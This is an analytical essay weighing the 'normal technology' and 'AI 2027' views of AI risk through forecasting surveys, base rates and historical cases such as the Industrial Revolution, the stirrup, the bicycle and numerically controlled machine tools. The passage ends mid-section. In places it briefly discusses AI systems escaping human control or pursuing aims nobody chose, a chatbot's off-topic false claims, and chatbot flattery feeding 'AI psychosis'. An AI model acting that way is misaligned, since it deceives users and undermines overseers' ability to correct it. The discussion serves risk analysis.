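# Is AI Unprecedented or More of the Same? Judging and Combining Two Ways of Reasoning about AI Risk

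## Two ways of placing AI in history

People who estimate the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) usually start by choosing a comparison, whether or not they state it. Many compare AI with steam power, electricity or the internet. Others think earlier technologies are a poor guide, because no steam engine could do intellectual work or help design the next one. The two groups make very different forecasts, even when they agree about the present.

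Suppose we ask how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2035, meaning the death of a tenth of the world's people within a few years. Someone who reasons from earlier technologies can consult a long record. Boilers exploded, mines collapsed and factories poisoned rivers, but no industrial technology killed on that scale so quickly, and regulators usually brought the worst dangers under control eventually. Recent figures fit the pattern. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Derek Thompson, 2026) noted that three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT, economic growth was average and unemployment was still under 5 percent. This person might answer 0.1 percent.

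Someone who reasons from AI's novelty can accept all these facts and might still answer 10 percent. Boilers did not plan, and nobody expected them to become more capable than the people running them. Growth would probably look ordinary in the years before a system that plans and could surpass its operators exists, so ordinary growth figures are little evidence about the years after.

Both people are imaginary, but real forecasters divide in much the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt in April and May 2023 to find out why. The organizers recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments), and 11 experts who were worried about AI. For eight weeks the two groups read background material and argued online and on video calls. Before and after,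 they estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent, so the final medians differed by a factor of more than 160.

Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of this gap. Both groups put the chance at about 90 percent that by 2100 AI will outperform people at cognitive work in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains. They disagreed about how long it will take for AI to get far beyond people in all relevant domains. Part of the gap came from different starting assumptions. The skeptics relied on the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried experts had in mind what happened to large mammals on most continents once humans arrived. The exercise shows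 how little eight weeks of argument changed the participants' views, but it doesn't measure expert opinion at large, because the organizers picked people who already disagreed.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, reached a similar result from public arguments. They used language models to break arguments about AI by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises, then looked for the premises on which optimists and pessimists contradicted each other. In the debate over existential risk, statements of fact made up 39 percent of the premises but only 19 percent of the root disagreements, while causal claims and forecasts together made up two-thirds of those disagreements. In the debate over jobs, forecasts alone accounted for nearly half. They call the jobs debate "continuity versus rupture", since one side expects new work to replace lost work, as it did before, and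 the other expects that pattern to fail now that machines do cognitive work. One podcast is a narrow source, and language models did the sorting, though human reviewers checked a sample of the extracted arguments.

The size of the event matters too. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked about a much smaller disaster, one in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave it a 62 percent chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster 70 percent. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happens, has an even chance of happening by 2035, which implies roughly a one in three chance by that year. Someone could accept these estimates without thinking AI is unprecedented, since railways and chemical plants have caused disasters that killed more than 50 people. The median expert gave a catastrophe that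 kills a tenth of humanity a 1 percent chance by 2050 if AI progress is slow, and a 5 percent chance if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

### The two views

On the continuity view, AI's effects will follow the patterns of earlier technologies and existing interests. On the discontinuity view, AI breaks those patterns, in speed, in kind or in who is in control.

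The best-known current versions of these views were both published in April 2025. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on April 3, predicts that superhuman AI will affect the world more over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. It presents a dated scenario in which AI takes over AI research and then surpasses people at every task. (Kokotajlo and colleagues chose 2027 as the single most likely year; their median estimates were somewhat later.) Twelve days later, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal technology" to mean a technology that people control and that spreads at the pace of institutions, however important it is. They offer the phrase as a description of present AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future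 and a prescription for how to treat it. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy.

Both labels are easy to misread. A "normal" technology can still have large effects, since Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal. "Discontinuity" here means a break with the historical pattern, which a smooth curve can produce. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to the Princeton essay, Kokotajlo's group wrote that their own model contains no discontinuities, only curves that become extremely steep. They compared it to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is barely higher than the one beside it but the slope is steep enough that nobody would want to ski down.

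### Terms used in the dispute

Historians and sociologists argued about what drives social change long before anyone applied the question to AI. Technological determinism is the thesis that technology develops by its own logic and determines how society changes. A parent who complains that smartphones ended conversation at dinner is reasoning like a determinist, because they treat the phone as the cause of the change. The social construction of technology is the rival thesis that social groups and their interests decide what form a technology takes and what it does. A constructionist would reply that advertising-funded companies designed the apps to hold attention, and that families and schools with other priorities can still change how people use phones.

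Political economy is the way ownership, markets and state power shape who gains and who decides. For example, the company that runs an app store decides which programs a phone's owner can install and how much of the price the programmer keeps. Thompson points out that new technologies have often produced monopolies that governments had to restrain, such as Standard Oil and AT&T.

The discontinuity view is only loosely tied to determinism, as is the continuity view to social construction. Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue for continuity, do reject determinism outright, including the idea of AI as an agent that determines its own future. But a person can also believe that companies and governments are choosing, step by step and for familiar motives, to build something without precedent. Such motives drive the plot of *AI 2027*, in which an American company races its domestic competitors and China.

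A general-purpose technology is one used across most of the economy, such as steam power, electricity or computing. Such a technology passes through several stages before it changes much. In Narayanan and Kapoor's usage, invention is the development of new AI methods, and innovation is the development of products that use them. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process by which adoption rises. In an example from a reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, one firm's decision to use the tool is adoption, and the tool's spread through the profession is diffusion. The continuity view expects slow change largely because this path is long.

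People use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) in many senses. Strong AGI here means AI that learns, adapts and works on its own at least as well as top humans at virtually everything. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a joint Asterisk article by the writers of both April documents, adopts a definition along these lines, with the shorthand "humans in the cloud". Such an AI would be like a colleague known only by email who keeps the accounts one month, learns contract law the next, and needs no more supervision than the best person in either job.

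Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all fields. No human champion can now compete with the best chess programs, and a superintelligence would have a comparable lead in science, business and politics. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the concept incoherent as usually framed, and expect few real-world tasks to allow such a lead.

Recursive self-improvement means that AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. A machinist who uses a lathe to cut more accurate parts for the next lathe is in a similar loop, but a person does the thinking each time. Both groups note in Asterisk that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are explicitly trying to automate AI research, but disagree over what would follow. Kokotajlo's group expects a rapid rise in capability, while Narayanan and Kapoor think other bottlenecks, such as a shortage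 of real-world data, could hold it back.

The last two terms come from forecasting. A reference class is the set of past cases to which a new case is compared, and a base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that set. Suppose a couple wants to know whether their new kitchen will be finished on time. If 15 of the last 20 kitchens in their street ran late, those 20 kitchens are the reference class and the base rate of delay is 75 percent. If they looked only at kitchens by their own builder, the base rate might be 30 percent, and they couldn't work out by arithmetic alone which set to use.

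### Why the choice of view matters

Forecasters of AI risk face a severe form of the couple's problem. If AI belongs with electricity and the internet, the base rate of human near-extinction is zero, though that class has only a handful of members. If AI's arrival is more like that of humans among the large mammals, the base rate of disaster for the less capable species is high. Some forecasters doubt that any class fits. Kokotajlo and his co-authors liken their task to predicting the course of a third world war, except that superhuman AI is "an even larger departure from past case studies". Without comparable cases, a forecaster has to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. In the 2023 exercise, the worried experts were willing to do that, while the skeptics tended to doubt that such arguments are very useful for prediction.

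The choice of view also affects how people read the news. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, interest in the normal-technology essay surged. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) told these new readers that they might not have understood the essay. It predicts slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing quickly, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's confidence in it. This position is consistent, but it means that evidence for or against their view has to come from outside the latest model, mainly from what happens when people use AI.

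Policy follows from the same choice. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, so governments should concentrate on deployment and on resilience, the capacity of institutions to adapt to unforeseen harms. They think that drastic measures aimed at an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be normal. Thompson's examples of American meatpacking and coal mining offer a precedent for correcting course late, since both industries went through a dangerous early period before regulation imposed order. But the AI Futures Project expects the decisive growth in capability to happen inside AI companies, which use their newest models for their own research with little to slow them down. If that is right, rules for hospitals and banks would apply too late, and a society might not get the chance to learn from its early mistakes.

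A reader might hope to settle somewhere in the middle. Narayanan and Kapoor warn in their guide that mixing the two worldviews can produce an inconsistent jumble. Yet they also write that their economic arguments and their safety arguments overlap very little, so that a person can coherently accept one set and stay undecided about the other. That leaves room to judge the claims one at a time. It is also possible to give each view a probability, and to keep its reasoning intact, without blending the two into a third. The work then falls into six steps:

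1. Separate the claims that people bundle together when they call AI "unprecedented" or "normal".
2. Check what caused social change in earlier cases, and when a technology left people little choice.
3. Test each of the main arguments about AI on its own evidence.
4. Choose the historical comparisons, and work out the base rates they give.
5. Choose observable signs that would be more probable if one view were true than if the other were.
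6. Combine the two views in a single forecast, with numbers.

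## Separating the claims in "unprecedented" and "normal"

A person who calls AI "unprecedented" may mean that it is improving faster than any earlier technology, that it will overturn the job market within a few years, or that no earlier machine could make plans. Someone can believe one of these claims without believing the others. The word "normal" is similarly ambiguous. Each word covers at least five claims, and each claim has one version that fits the continuity view and another that fits the discontinuity view.

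| Claim | Continuity version | Discontinuity version |
|---|---|---|
| How fast capabilities grow | AI will keep improving at roughly its recent pace. | Once AI does AI research, it will improve more in a year than in the previous ten. |
| How fast society changes | Most firms will need decades to reorganize around AI. | AI will do most office work within five years of becoming able to. |
| Whether AI is a new kind of thing | AI extends what people can do, as computers did. | AI is the first technology that can do people's thinking for them. |
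| Who or what directs it | Companies, governments and users will decide what AI does. | AI systems will pursue aims that nobody chose and nobody can correct. |
| What should be done | Regulators should adapt existing rules to each use of AI. | Governments should restrict the most capable systems before anyone builds them. |

Five claims with two possible answers each allow 32 positions, and many are reasonable. For example, AI could improve quickly while hospitals took 20 years to change how they treat patients. It could also improve slowly while governments handed it one decision after another, until nobody remembered how to take them back.

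The claims are logically separate, but a forecaster shouldn't treat them as statistically independent. Suppose a forecaster thinks very fast capability growth has a 50 percent chance of happening, and that the chance of people losing control of AI is 35 percent if it happens and 5 percent if it doesn't. The overall chance of losing control is then 20 percent, and the chance of both very fast growth and loss of control is 17.5 percent (0.5 × 0.35). Multiplying the overall figures, 50 percent and 20 percent, would give only 10 percent.

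### Where the two camps stand

Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis contains a prediction and a prescription that are easy to confuse. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay calls AI a tool "that we can and should remain in control of", which both predicts that we can keep control and recommends that we do. The prediction and the prescription need different support. For example, someone who expects control to be very hard to keep may want even more strongly to keep it.

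Combining prediction and prescription also makes the thesis hard to test. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that their view is as much a prescription as a prediction, and that human choices could lead to radically different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*. If governments ignored their advice and AI escaped control, critics would say the forecast had failed, while Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that nobody had followed the prescription. To test their view, we have to judge the forecast separately from the prescription.

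Their firmest predictions are about society and control. They expect decades of slow economic change with people in charge, and they think a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI, much as many factory workers now monitor machines. They commit to much less about capabilities. They accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely and that methods may improve suddenly, though they think AI will take over AI research gradually. In their guide, they maintain that the thesis would hold even if AI improved itself, since many limits on its power lie outside the system. But they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens, so even they don't treat their claims about society as fully independent of those about capabilities.

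The AI Futures Project expects a self-improvement loop within 2 to 10 years to cause a "profound jump in capabilities". Here "jump" means a large change in a short time, which is compatible with the steep but unbroken curve the group forecasts. The group expects the break with history to come in how fast society changes and who ends up in control. Its position on control is mixed, because *AI 2027* has alternative endings that depend on whether people take the warnings seriously.

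Other writers side with each camp on different claims. In Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025), the columnist Ethan Zuckerman is "deeply sympathetic" to the argument that AI will spread slowly, but finds AI's behavior unlike that of any earlier technology. His example is Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. For about a day in May 2025, it answered most questions, even ones about the weather, with debunked claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Zuckerman, who has programmed for more than 40 years, was used to computers that followed their instructions exactly, even when the instructions were wrong.

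The Grok episode supports Zuckerman's view that AI is strange. It is weaker evidence that AI directs itself, because one explanation he considers plausible is that the company's staff made a mistake when they changed the hidden instructions sent with every question. If so, the machine misbehaved because of ordinary human error, even though the technology was new.

### Gradual change can be new in kind

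The Substack writer oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) that Narayanan and Kapoor conflate several claims. On this reading, they start from the claim that AI's effects arrive gradually, infer that AI is continuous with past technologies, and conclude that it is normal. The critic accepts much of the starting point, and thinks they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the job market will be unrecognizable in 2035, but rejects the inference because a slow transformation can still differ in kind from every earlier one. Slow adoption is a fact about institutions, and it doesn't settle what AI is or what the world will look like in 50 years.

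Gradual change can, logically, produce something unprecedented. Birds descend from dinosaurs, even though no dinosaur ever hatched a chick of a different species. Similarly, today's AI could be unlike anything before it even though people could see for years that something like it was coming.

The critic also needs a reason to think that AI is new in kind, and argues that earlier technologies complemented human thought, while AI emulates it and can act on the world itself. Whether AI acts in that sense is a separate dispute about machine agency. The critic adds that people tend to judge possible changes by the largest they have seen, and quotes the Roman poet Lucretius on a man who thinks a small river is huge because he has never seen a bigger one. This tendency explains how people might overlook a great change, but it doesn't show that one is coming.

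Narayanan and Kapoor's guide appeared in September 2025, before this critique, and answers part of it. They write that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. Cars and social media had effects on society that nobody could have predicted from the technology alone, because the effects came from how people used it. They see the same thing with chatbots. Most observers didn't foresee how many people would take up AI companions, or that chatbots' flattery would contribute to what the press calls "AI psychosis". But the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialized by the time they wrote. They also cite a 2021 essay in which Kokotajlo tried to predict the years to 2026. They call its technical predictions "eerily accurate", but say its predictions about society were mostly in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo has conceded.

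This refutes the idea that they think AI is dull. (They say that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.) It doesn't answer the charge that they infer what AI is from how fast it spreads. They reply to that in the guide, where they say they aren't sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. Their core thesis is that a long chain of causes separates a new capability from its effects on society, and that people can intervene at many points along it. They call this "a very weak claim" that many readers find almost tautological.

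The answer is fair, but such a weak claim can't support much. People won't necessarily manage to control AI just because the chain is long, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue separately that they will. The critic also needs a further argument, because a technology can be new in kind without being dangerous. When surgeons began to use ether in the 1840s, they could operate on patients who felt nothing. That was new in kind, but doctors stayed in control of it. Novelty raises the risk only if it weakens people's ability to intervene, for instance because the technology can work around them. Much of the disagreement over the word "normal" is therefore about whether people can control AI.

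The two sides are closer on policy. oliviahelens thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor may well be right to recommend resilience and decentralization, and that the reason is that AI is *not* normal. So we can't infer what someone believes about AI from the policy they support.

### A worked example: the British Industrial Revolution

Economic historians have argued for decades over whether Britain's Industrial Revolution, usually dated from the 1760s to the 1830s, was a break with the past. Both sides had much the same evidence, so the dispute shows clearly how the choice of measure affects the answer.

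In 1962, Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published the classic estimates of Britain's past economic growth, using modern national accounting. They found that growth accelerated markedly from the 1780s. By the early nineteenth century, they estimated, total output was growing by around 3 percent a year and industrial output by around 4 percent, both faster than ever before.

From the 1980s, Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley revised these figures downward. Deane and Cole had used an unsuitable price index to remove inflation from their nineteenth-century figures. Their eighteenth-century index was also flawed, as Harley explains in *Foundations of British Quantitative Economic History*, because they had no direct measure of output for the larger manufacturing industries that traded abroad and used the volume of imports and exports instead. The index therefore accelerated automatically when trade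 boomed in the 1780s and 1790s. Their own data on textiles should have raised doubts, since textile output rose by only a third between 1770 and 1800 while their manufacturing index more than doubled.

In *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (2002), Crafts compared his revised output figures with Charles Feinstein's calculations from the older data. In *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (2019), he updated the figures for total factor productivity, the part of growth not accounted for by added labor and capital. The figures for output per worker come from his *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (2020).

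| Growth per year | Older estimates | Revised estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Total output, early period | 1.1% (1761–1800) | 0.6% (1760–1780) |
| Total output, later period | 2.7% (1801–1830) | 1.7% (1780–1831) |
| Output per worker | 1.3% (1800–1830) | just under 0.4% (1770–1830) |
| Total factor productivity | 1.3% (1801–1830) | 0.19% (1801–1830) |

Only the last row compares the same years, but the difference is large in every row. Over 30 years, an economy growing at 2.7 percent a year more than doubles, while one growing at 1.7 percent expands by about two-thirds. On the revised figures, steam power, the most famous technology of the age, added less than 0.01 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker before 1830.

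Berg and Hudson (1990), in *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution*, replied that the revisers had missed the revolution because they looked for it in national totals. They based part of their case on flaws in the data. The figures on occupations came mainly from burial records, which document women's and children's work very poorly, and the samples of industries left out chemicals and engineering.

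Their other argument, that growth and technical change are different things, would hold even if the totals were perfect. Papermaking grew slowly while it moved into mechanized factories, whereas coal mining grew at a respectable rate with mostly manual methods. Children's work changed too. The original spinning jenny, a hand-powered machine for spinning several threads at once, had a horizontal wheel that required a posture most comfortable for children aged nine to twelve.

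Wool is their best example. Britain's output of wool textiles rose by 150 percent over the eighteenth century, which is less than 1 percent a year, but Yorkshire's share of it rose from about 20 percent to about 60 percent. If national output rose from 100 to 250, Yorkshire's rose from 20 to 150, while the rest of the country's rose from 80 to 100. Even Yorkshire's growth averaged only about 2 percent a year. The break was in how people there organized the trade, with new kinds of cloth, new sources of credit and new commercial links.

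Later research supports Berg and Hudson's second argument better than their first. When Stephen Broadberry and colleagues rebuilt the output figures in 2015, they broadly confirmed that growth was slow. Crafts (2014), in *Productivity Growth during the British Industrial Revolution*, raised his estimate of industrial workers' productivity growth, but not to the level earlier writers had claimed. Yet the revised figures also show that progress was concentrated. In the 2002 calculations, output per worker grew by 0.78 percentage points a year between 1780 and 1860, and a few modernized sectors such as cotton, iron and railways contributed 0.46 of them.

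Crafts still called the period a "historical discontinuity", and population growth helps explain why. Britain's population grew by about 0.36 percent a year between 1700 and 1770, and by 1.13 percent a year over the next 50 years. In the earlier economy, any rate above about 0.5 percent would have pushed wages down. Crafts estimates that the extra people would have cut real wages by about a quarter by 1820 if the old pattern had held. Instead, real wages rose by about 12 percent. That slow rise looks like continuity on a chart of wages, but it broke the earlier pattern in which rapid population growth lowered wages.

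The Industrial Revolution therefore continued earlier trends in national growth, but it broke with the past in the location and organization of the wool trade and in the link between population and wages. The same could be true of AI. Figures for economic growth and unemployment are national totals, so they can't rule out a radical change in a few occupations or regions. But anyone who claims there is a change that the totals don't show has to identify where it is and measure it, as Berg and Hudson did for Yorkshire. The episode is also a poor guide to what a fast technology does to workers, because productivity grew so slowly. Crafts finds that labor's share of national income rose slightly, from about 56 percent in 1800 to 60 percent in 1860, and advises economists to look elsewhere for an example of machines severely cutting that share.

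### A checklist for taking an argument apart

Take the argument "AI is spreading slowly, so we needn't worry about losing control of it."

1. Cross out "normal" and "unprecedented" wherever they appear, and write in the claims that the argument needs. Here they are about how fast society changes and who directs AI.
2. Give each claim a measure, a place and a period. "Spreading slowly" might mean the share of American working hours spent using AI in 2026.
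3. Note which claims come with evidence. Figures on adoption support the first claim here and leave the second unsupported.
4. Find the missing premise that connects them. In this case it is that people can lose control of AI only after it has spread widely, which someone could dispute by pointing to what happens inside AI companies.
5. Separate the forecast from the advice, and check whether the advice would still be sensible if the forecast were wrong.
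6. Before multiplying any probabilities, check whether one claim would make another more likely.

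## Checking what caused social change: four disputed cases

Many arguments about AI include a causal claim, such as that it has destroyed a certain kind of job or will strengthen dictators. Such claims are easy to make about any machine, because new machines keep arriving and societies keep changing. A reviewer in The Spectator (1962) recalled George Miller's claim, made in 1832, that card-playing had been an essential preparation for modern life because it brought men and women together socially. Playing cards did come before modern life, but so did many other things, so the timing alone doesn't show that cards helped cause it.

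Historians have quarreled over claims like this for decades, and their quarrels can teach a forecaster what to ask. Lynn White, a historian of medieval technology, warned in 1973 that history can't answer specific questions about present technology, because its events don't repeat. White thought it could still point analysts to questions they tend to overlook. Four are especially useful:

1. Did the change come where the machine came?
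2. Did the change fail to come where the machine was absent?
3. Did people drop a workable alternative, and if so, who dropped it?
4. Who gained?

Questions 1 and 2 test whether the machine made a difference. Questions 3 and 4 help show whether people could have had a different machine and whose interests shaped the one they got.

### The stirrup and feudalism

White's own best-known claim is hard to defend on question 1. In *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), White argued that in western Europe the stirrup led to feudalism, the system in which lords granted land to warriors in return for military service.

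In the proposed mechanism, stirrups brace a rider against falling sideways. A rider without them has to strike with the strength of his arm, but one with stirrups and a high saddle can clamp a lance under his arm and let the moving horse deliver the blow. Historians call this mounted shock combat. Horses, armor and years of training were expensive, so, according to the proposal, the rulers of the Franks, who governed much of what is now France and western Germany, gave their warriors land to pay for them.

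White built on the work of Heinrich Brunner, a nineteenth-century German historian. Brunner thought the Franks turned to cavalry after they fought a Muslim army at Tours in 732. Their leader, Charles Martel, confiscated church lands, in Brunner's view to support horsemen, and in 758 Martel's son Pepin began to demand horses as tribute from the Saxons. White added that the stirrup caused this turn to cavalry, and cited changes in language and weapons as evidence. For example, the Franks gave up their throwing axe for long swords and lances, which suit a man on horseback. According to a 1965 review in International Socialism, White also argued that shock combat required heavier armor, which stimulated metalworking, and that the need to pierce this armor encouraged more powerful crossbows.

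A chain of causes is less probable than any one of its links. White's argument holds only if the Franks adopted stirrups by about the 730s, used them for shock combat, granted land because of the cost of horsemen, and created feudalism through those grants. If each step had a 70 percent chance of being true given the steps before it, the whole chain would have a 24 percent chance.

Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton attacked the argument in the journal *Past & Present* in 1963. They disputed White's dates and use of sources, and wrote that the stirrup "made new methods possible, not inevitable." They pointed out that other societies had stirrups without feudalism. Chinese riders used them centuries before the Franks did, and the English had them but still fought on foot at Hastings in 1066.

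White anticipated part of this objection in his 1962 book, where he wrote that a new device "merely opens a door" and compels nobody to enter, and that the English had failed to see what stirrups were good for. This is a reasonable defense, but it gives up much of the original claim. If two peoples had the same device and only one built a feudal army around it, the explanation has to include how the two peoples differed.

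Question 2 is harder to answer. Armored cavalry existed in the third century BC, long before anyone in Europe had stirrups, which suggests that heavy horsemen didn't need them. White replied that these riders were essentially archers in armor. The military historian Stephen Morillo has proposed instead that cavalry tends to dominate where governments are weak, because good infantry needs a central government to train it, while rural nobles can bring up their own sons to fight on horseback. He cites medieval Japan and China as parallels to eighth-century Europe.

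Historians still agree that cavalry became the Franks' preferred way of fighting at about the time feudalism emerged there, but few would now defend White's explanation. According to course materials from MIT OpenCourseWare (2016), the most damaging criticism came from the historian Bernard Bachrach, who argued that Martel's armies made little use of the stirrup. If true, this would make the first step of White's explanation wrong.

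### The bicycle

White and his critics argued about what a finished device did to society. Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, asked how a device gets its form. They borrowed a rule from sociologists of science, who try to explain true and false beliefs in the same way. Under this rule, a sociologist can't explain belief in X-rays by saying that X-rays exist, but explain belief in N-rays, which don't exist, by the psychology of the physicists who reported them. When the rule is applied to machines, an analyst can't explain a design's success by saying that it worked, and has to find out for whom it worked and who decided.

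Their main example is the bicycle. In the 1870s, the standard machine was the high-wheeler, whose pedals turned the front wheel directly. Each turn of the pedals moved the rider forward by the wheel's circumference, which was nearly 16 feet for a 60-inch wheel. Makers who wanted more speed therefore built bigger wheels. The rider sat high and far forward, and a stone in the road could throw him over the handlebars.

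Pinch and Bijker begin by identifying the relevant social groups, meaning groups whose members share an understanding of the high-wheeler. Young athletic men liked it partly because it was dangerous and they could show off on it. Women, who were expected to ride in long skirts, and older men considered it unsafe and almost unusable. Pinch and Bijker call this "interpretative flexibility": the same object was a good bicycle for one group and a bad one for another. This affected design because makers responded to different complaints with different solutions. Some moved the saddle back, some built tricycles, and others used a smaller front wheel with levers.

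In 1879, Harry Lawson patented a low bicycle with a chain that drove the back wheel. A chain lets the wheel turn more than once for each turn of the pedals, so a 28-inch wheel geared at slightly over two to one goes as far with each pedal turn as a 60-inch wheel driven directly. Lawson's model sold poorly, but John Kemp Starley's Rover of 1885, which also had a chain, became the pattern for the "safety" bicycle.

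The last step is closure, when the groups stop treating the design as an open problem. *The Social Construction*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, describes two ways this happened. One was to advertise the problem as solved. The makers of the Facile, a lower version of the high-wheeler, promised almost absolute safety, although its riders could still pitch forward. The other was to change the problem. John Dunlop offered the air-filled tire in 1888 as a cure for vibration. Sporting cyclists didn't mind vibration and rejected the tire, and many engineers thought it ugly and impractical. When riders with air tires began to win races, the sporting cyclists adopted them for speed. After 1898, people took low wheels, a diamond-shaped frame and air tires for granted.

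The story shows that there was no single measure by which the safety bicycle was bound to win. It is weaker evidence that social groups decide everything. Cyclists decided that speed mattered more than comfort, but they learned from racing that air tires were faster. And without a good chain, a big wheel was the obvious way to go fast, whatever anyone wanted.

The cycling historian Nick Clayton later challenged the account, and Pinch and Bijker replied. Another criticism concerns power. *The Social Construction of Technology* proposes adding ideas from political economy to the approach, to account for the structures that influence technology design. The bicycle is an easy case in this respect because riders could refuse to buy a model they disliked, whereas factory workers seldom get to choose their machines.

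### Automatic machine tools

Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, cut metal into parts for other machines. In the 1940s, skilled machinists guided them with cranks and levers. Engineers wanted to automate the work, but most shops made small batches of many different parts, so the machines had to remain versatile. The hard part was getting the machinist's knowledge onto a tape the machine could follow.

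Engineers at General Electric (GE), Gisholt and a few smaller companies developed one solution, "record-playback", in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made the first part by hand while a recorder stored the machine's movements on magnetic tape, which then guided the machine to make identical copies. The other solution, numerical control, came from John Parsons, an air force subcontractor, and engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who demonstrated it in 1952. A programmer described the part mathematically, worked out the path of the cutting tool and coded it as hundreds or thousands of instructions, so no machinist was needed to make the first part.

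Numerical control became the standard, while GE never really marketed record-playback. The historian David Noble argues in *Social choice in machine design* (1979) that a major reason was that managers wanted to control the shop floor. Machinists who set the speed of their own machines could hold back output, and they did so to protect their pay rates and avoid layoffs. In 1946 machinists led the biggest strike in GE's history, and soon afterward the company's engineers secretly began their automation project. At demonstrations of record-playback, one potential customer asked instead for a machine that would do "what we say, not what we do". A GE consulting engineer who worked on both systems told Noble that numerical control gave management firm control of the process, and asked why managers shouldn't have it.

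Noble also gives technical and military reasons. Record-playback couldn't make the complex aircraft parts that the air force wanted, which required cutting along four or five axes. Numerical control was also expected to save more on templates, tooling and labor. The air force spent at least $62 million developing and spreading it between 1949 and 1959, and committed to pay for more than 100 machines in its contractors' factories when the only complete one was in an MIT laboratory. Noble emphasizes managers' desire for control because other writers usually leave it out, which is a good reason to discuss it but not evidence of how much it mattered.

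Evidence from Britain suggests that managers' desire for control wasn't enough. Hamilton (1997) describes four British projects of the mid-1950s to develop automatic controls for machine tools. The expected market failed to appear, and the firms abandoned all the early projects. British managers also had disputes with machinists, so they should have been eager to buy if control was the decisive motive. This fits the idea that air force money made the difference in America, although the British projects may have failed for other reasons.

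Noble expanded the argument into a book, *Forces of Production* (1984). *David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in the history of technology journal *Technology and Culture*, recounts how the book divided reviewers. The labor historian David Brody, who shared Noble's interest in workers' control, found it dogmatic and saw a gap between what the military wanted and what corporations wanted. Merritt Roe Smith admired the research but thought Noble neglected chronology and economic explanations.

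B. Kuttner, who ran a company in the industry, objected in a 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books that small workshops had embraced numerical control because it suited batches of 50 to 2,000 parts. Kuttner estimated that these shops had about 90 percent of the machines, and had never seen the change succeed without an experienced machinist in charge. James Fallows, who had reviewed the book, replied with a 1983 survey in which plants with more than 100 employees had 60 percent of the numerically controlled machines. But these figures don't fully support Noble either, because the same plants had 60 percent of all machine tools. By 1983, numerical control was therefore no more concentrated in large plants than machine tools in general.

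Noble's best evidence comes from what happened after managers installed the machines. They had hoped to replace skilled machinists with people who pressed buttons, but tools wore down, castings varied and programs contained errors, so someone who understood metal had to intervene. Operators also kept restricting output. Many set the cutting-speed dial to 70 or 80 percent, and some managers responded by programming the machines to run at 130 percent.

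Noble then compares two factories with the same types of computer-controlled machine. At GE's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, management didn't allow operators to edit the programs, and often locked the controls. The state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, had a similar number of employees and made similar products, but there the operators learned programming and routinely rewrote programs to suit themselves. Noble attributes the difference to a strong union, helpful laws and a project begun in 1971 in which the union hired computer scientists to study new systems. Two factories are a small sample, and Noble clearly preferred the Norwegian one. Still, the comparison is good evidence that the type of machine didn't determine who controlled it.

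Record-playback could have been a workable alternative for small shops making ordinary parts, but not for making the air force's most complicated parts. A 1968 study that Noble cites found six British machines of this type in use, and their operators had kept their pay scale and their control of the work. Machinists had no say, while the air force's needs, GE's potential customers and the managers who wanted more control all counted against record-playback.

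### Low bridges and tomato harvesters

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner distinguishes two ways technology can be political. In the first, people use a technology's design to settle a dispute about power, although another design was possible. In the second, a technology requires, or at least strongly favors, a particular arrangement of power. Winner's clearest example of the second is the atom bomb, which needs a rigid chain of command under any government. Solar panels are a weaker example, since many of their supporters think they suit local control but don't require it.

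Winner's most famous example belongs to the first sense. Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public building from the 1920s onward, built about 200 low bridges over Long Island's parkways. Some had only nine feet of clearance at the curb, while buses were about 12 feet tall. Winner wrote that Moses deliberately built the bridges low to keep out poor and Black New Yorkers, who mostly used public transport, and so limit their access to the public park at Jones Beach.

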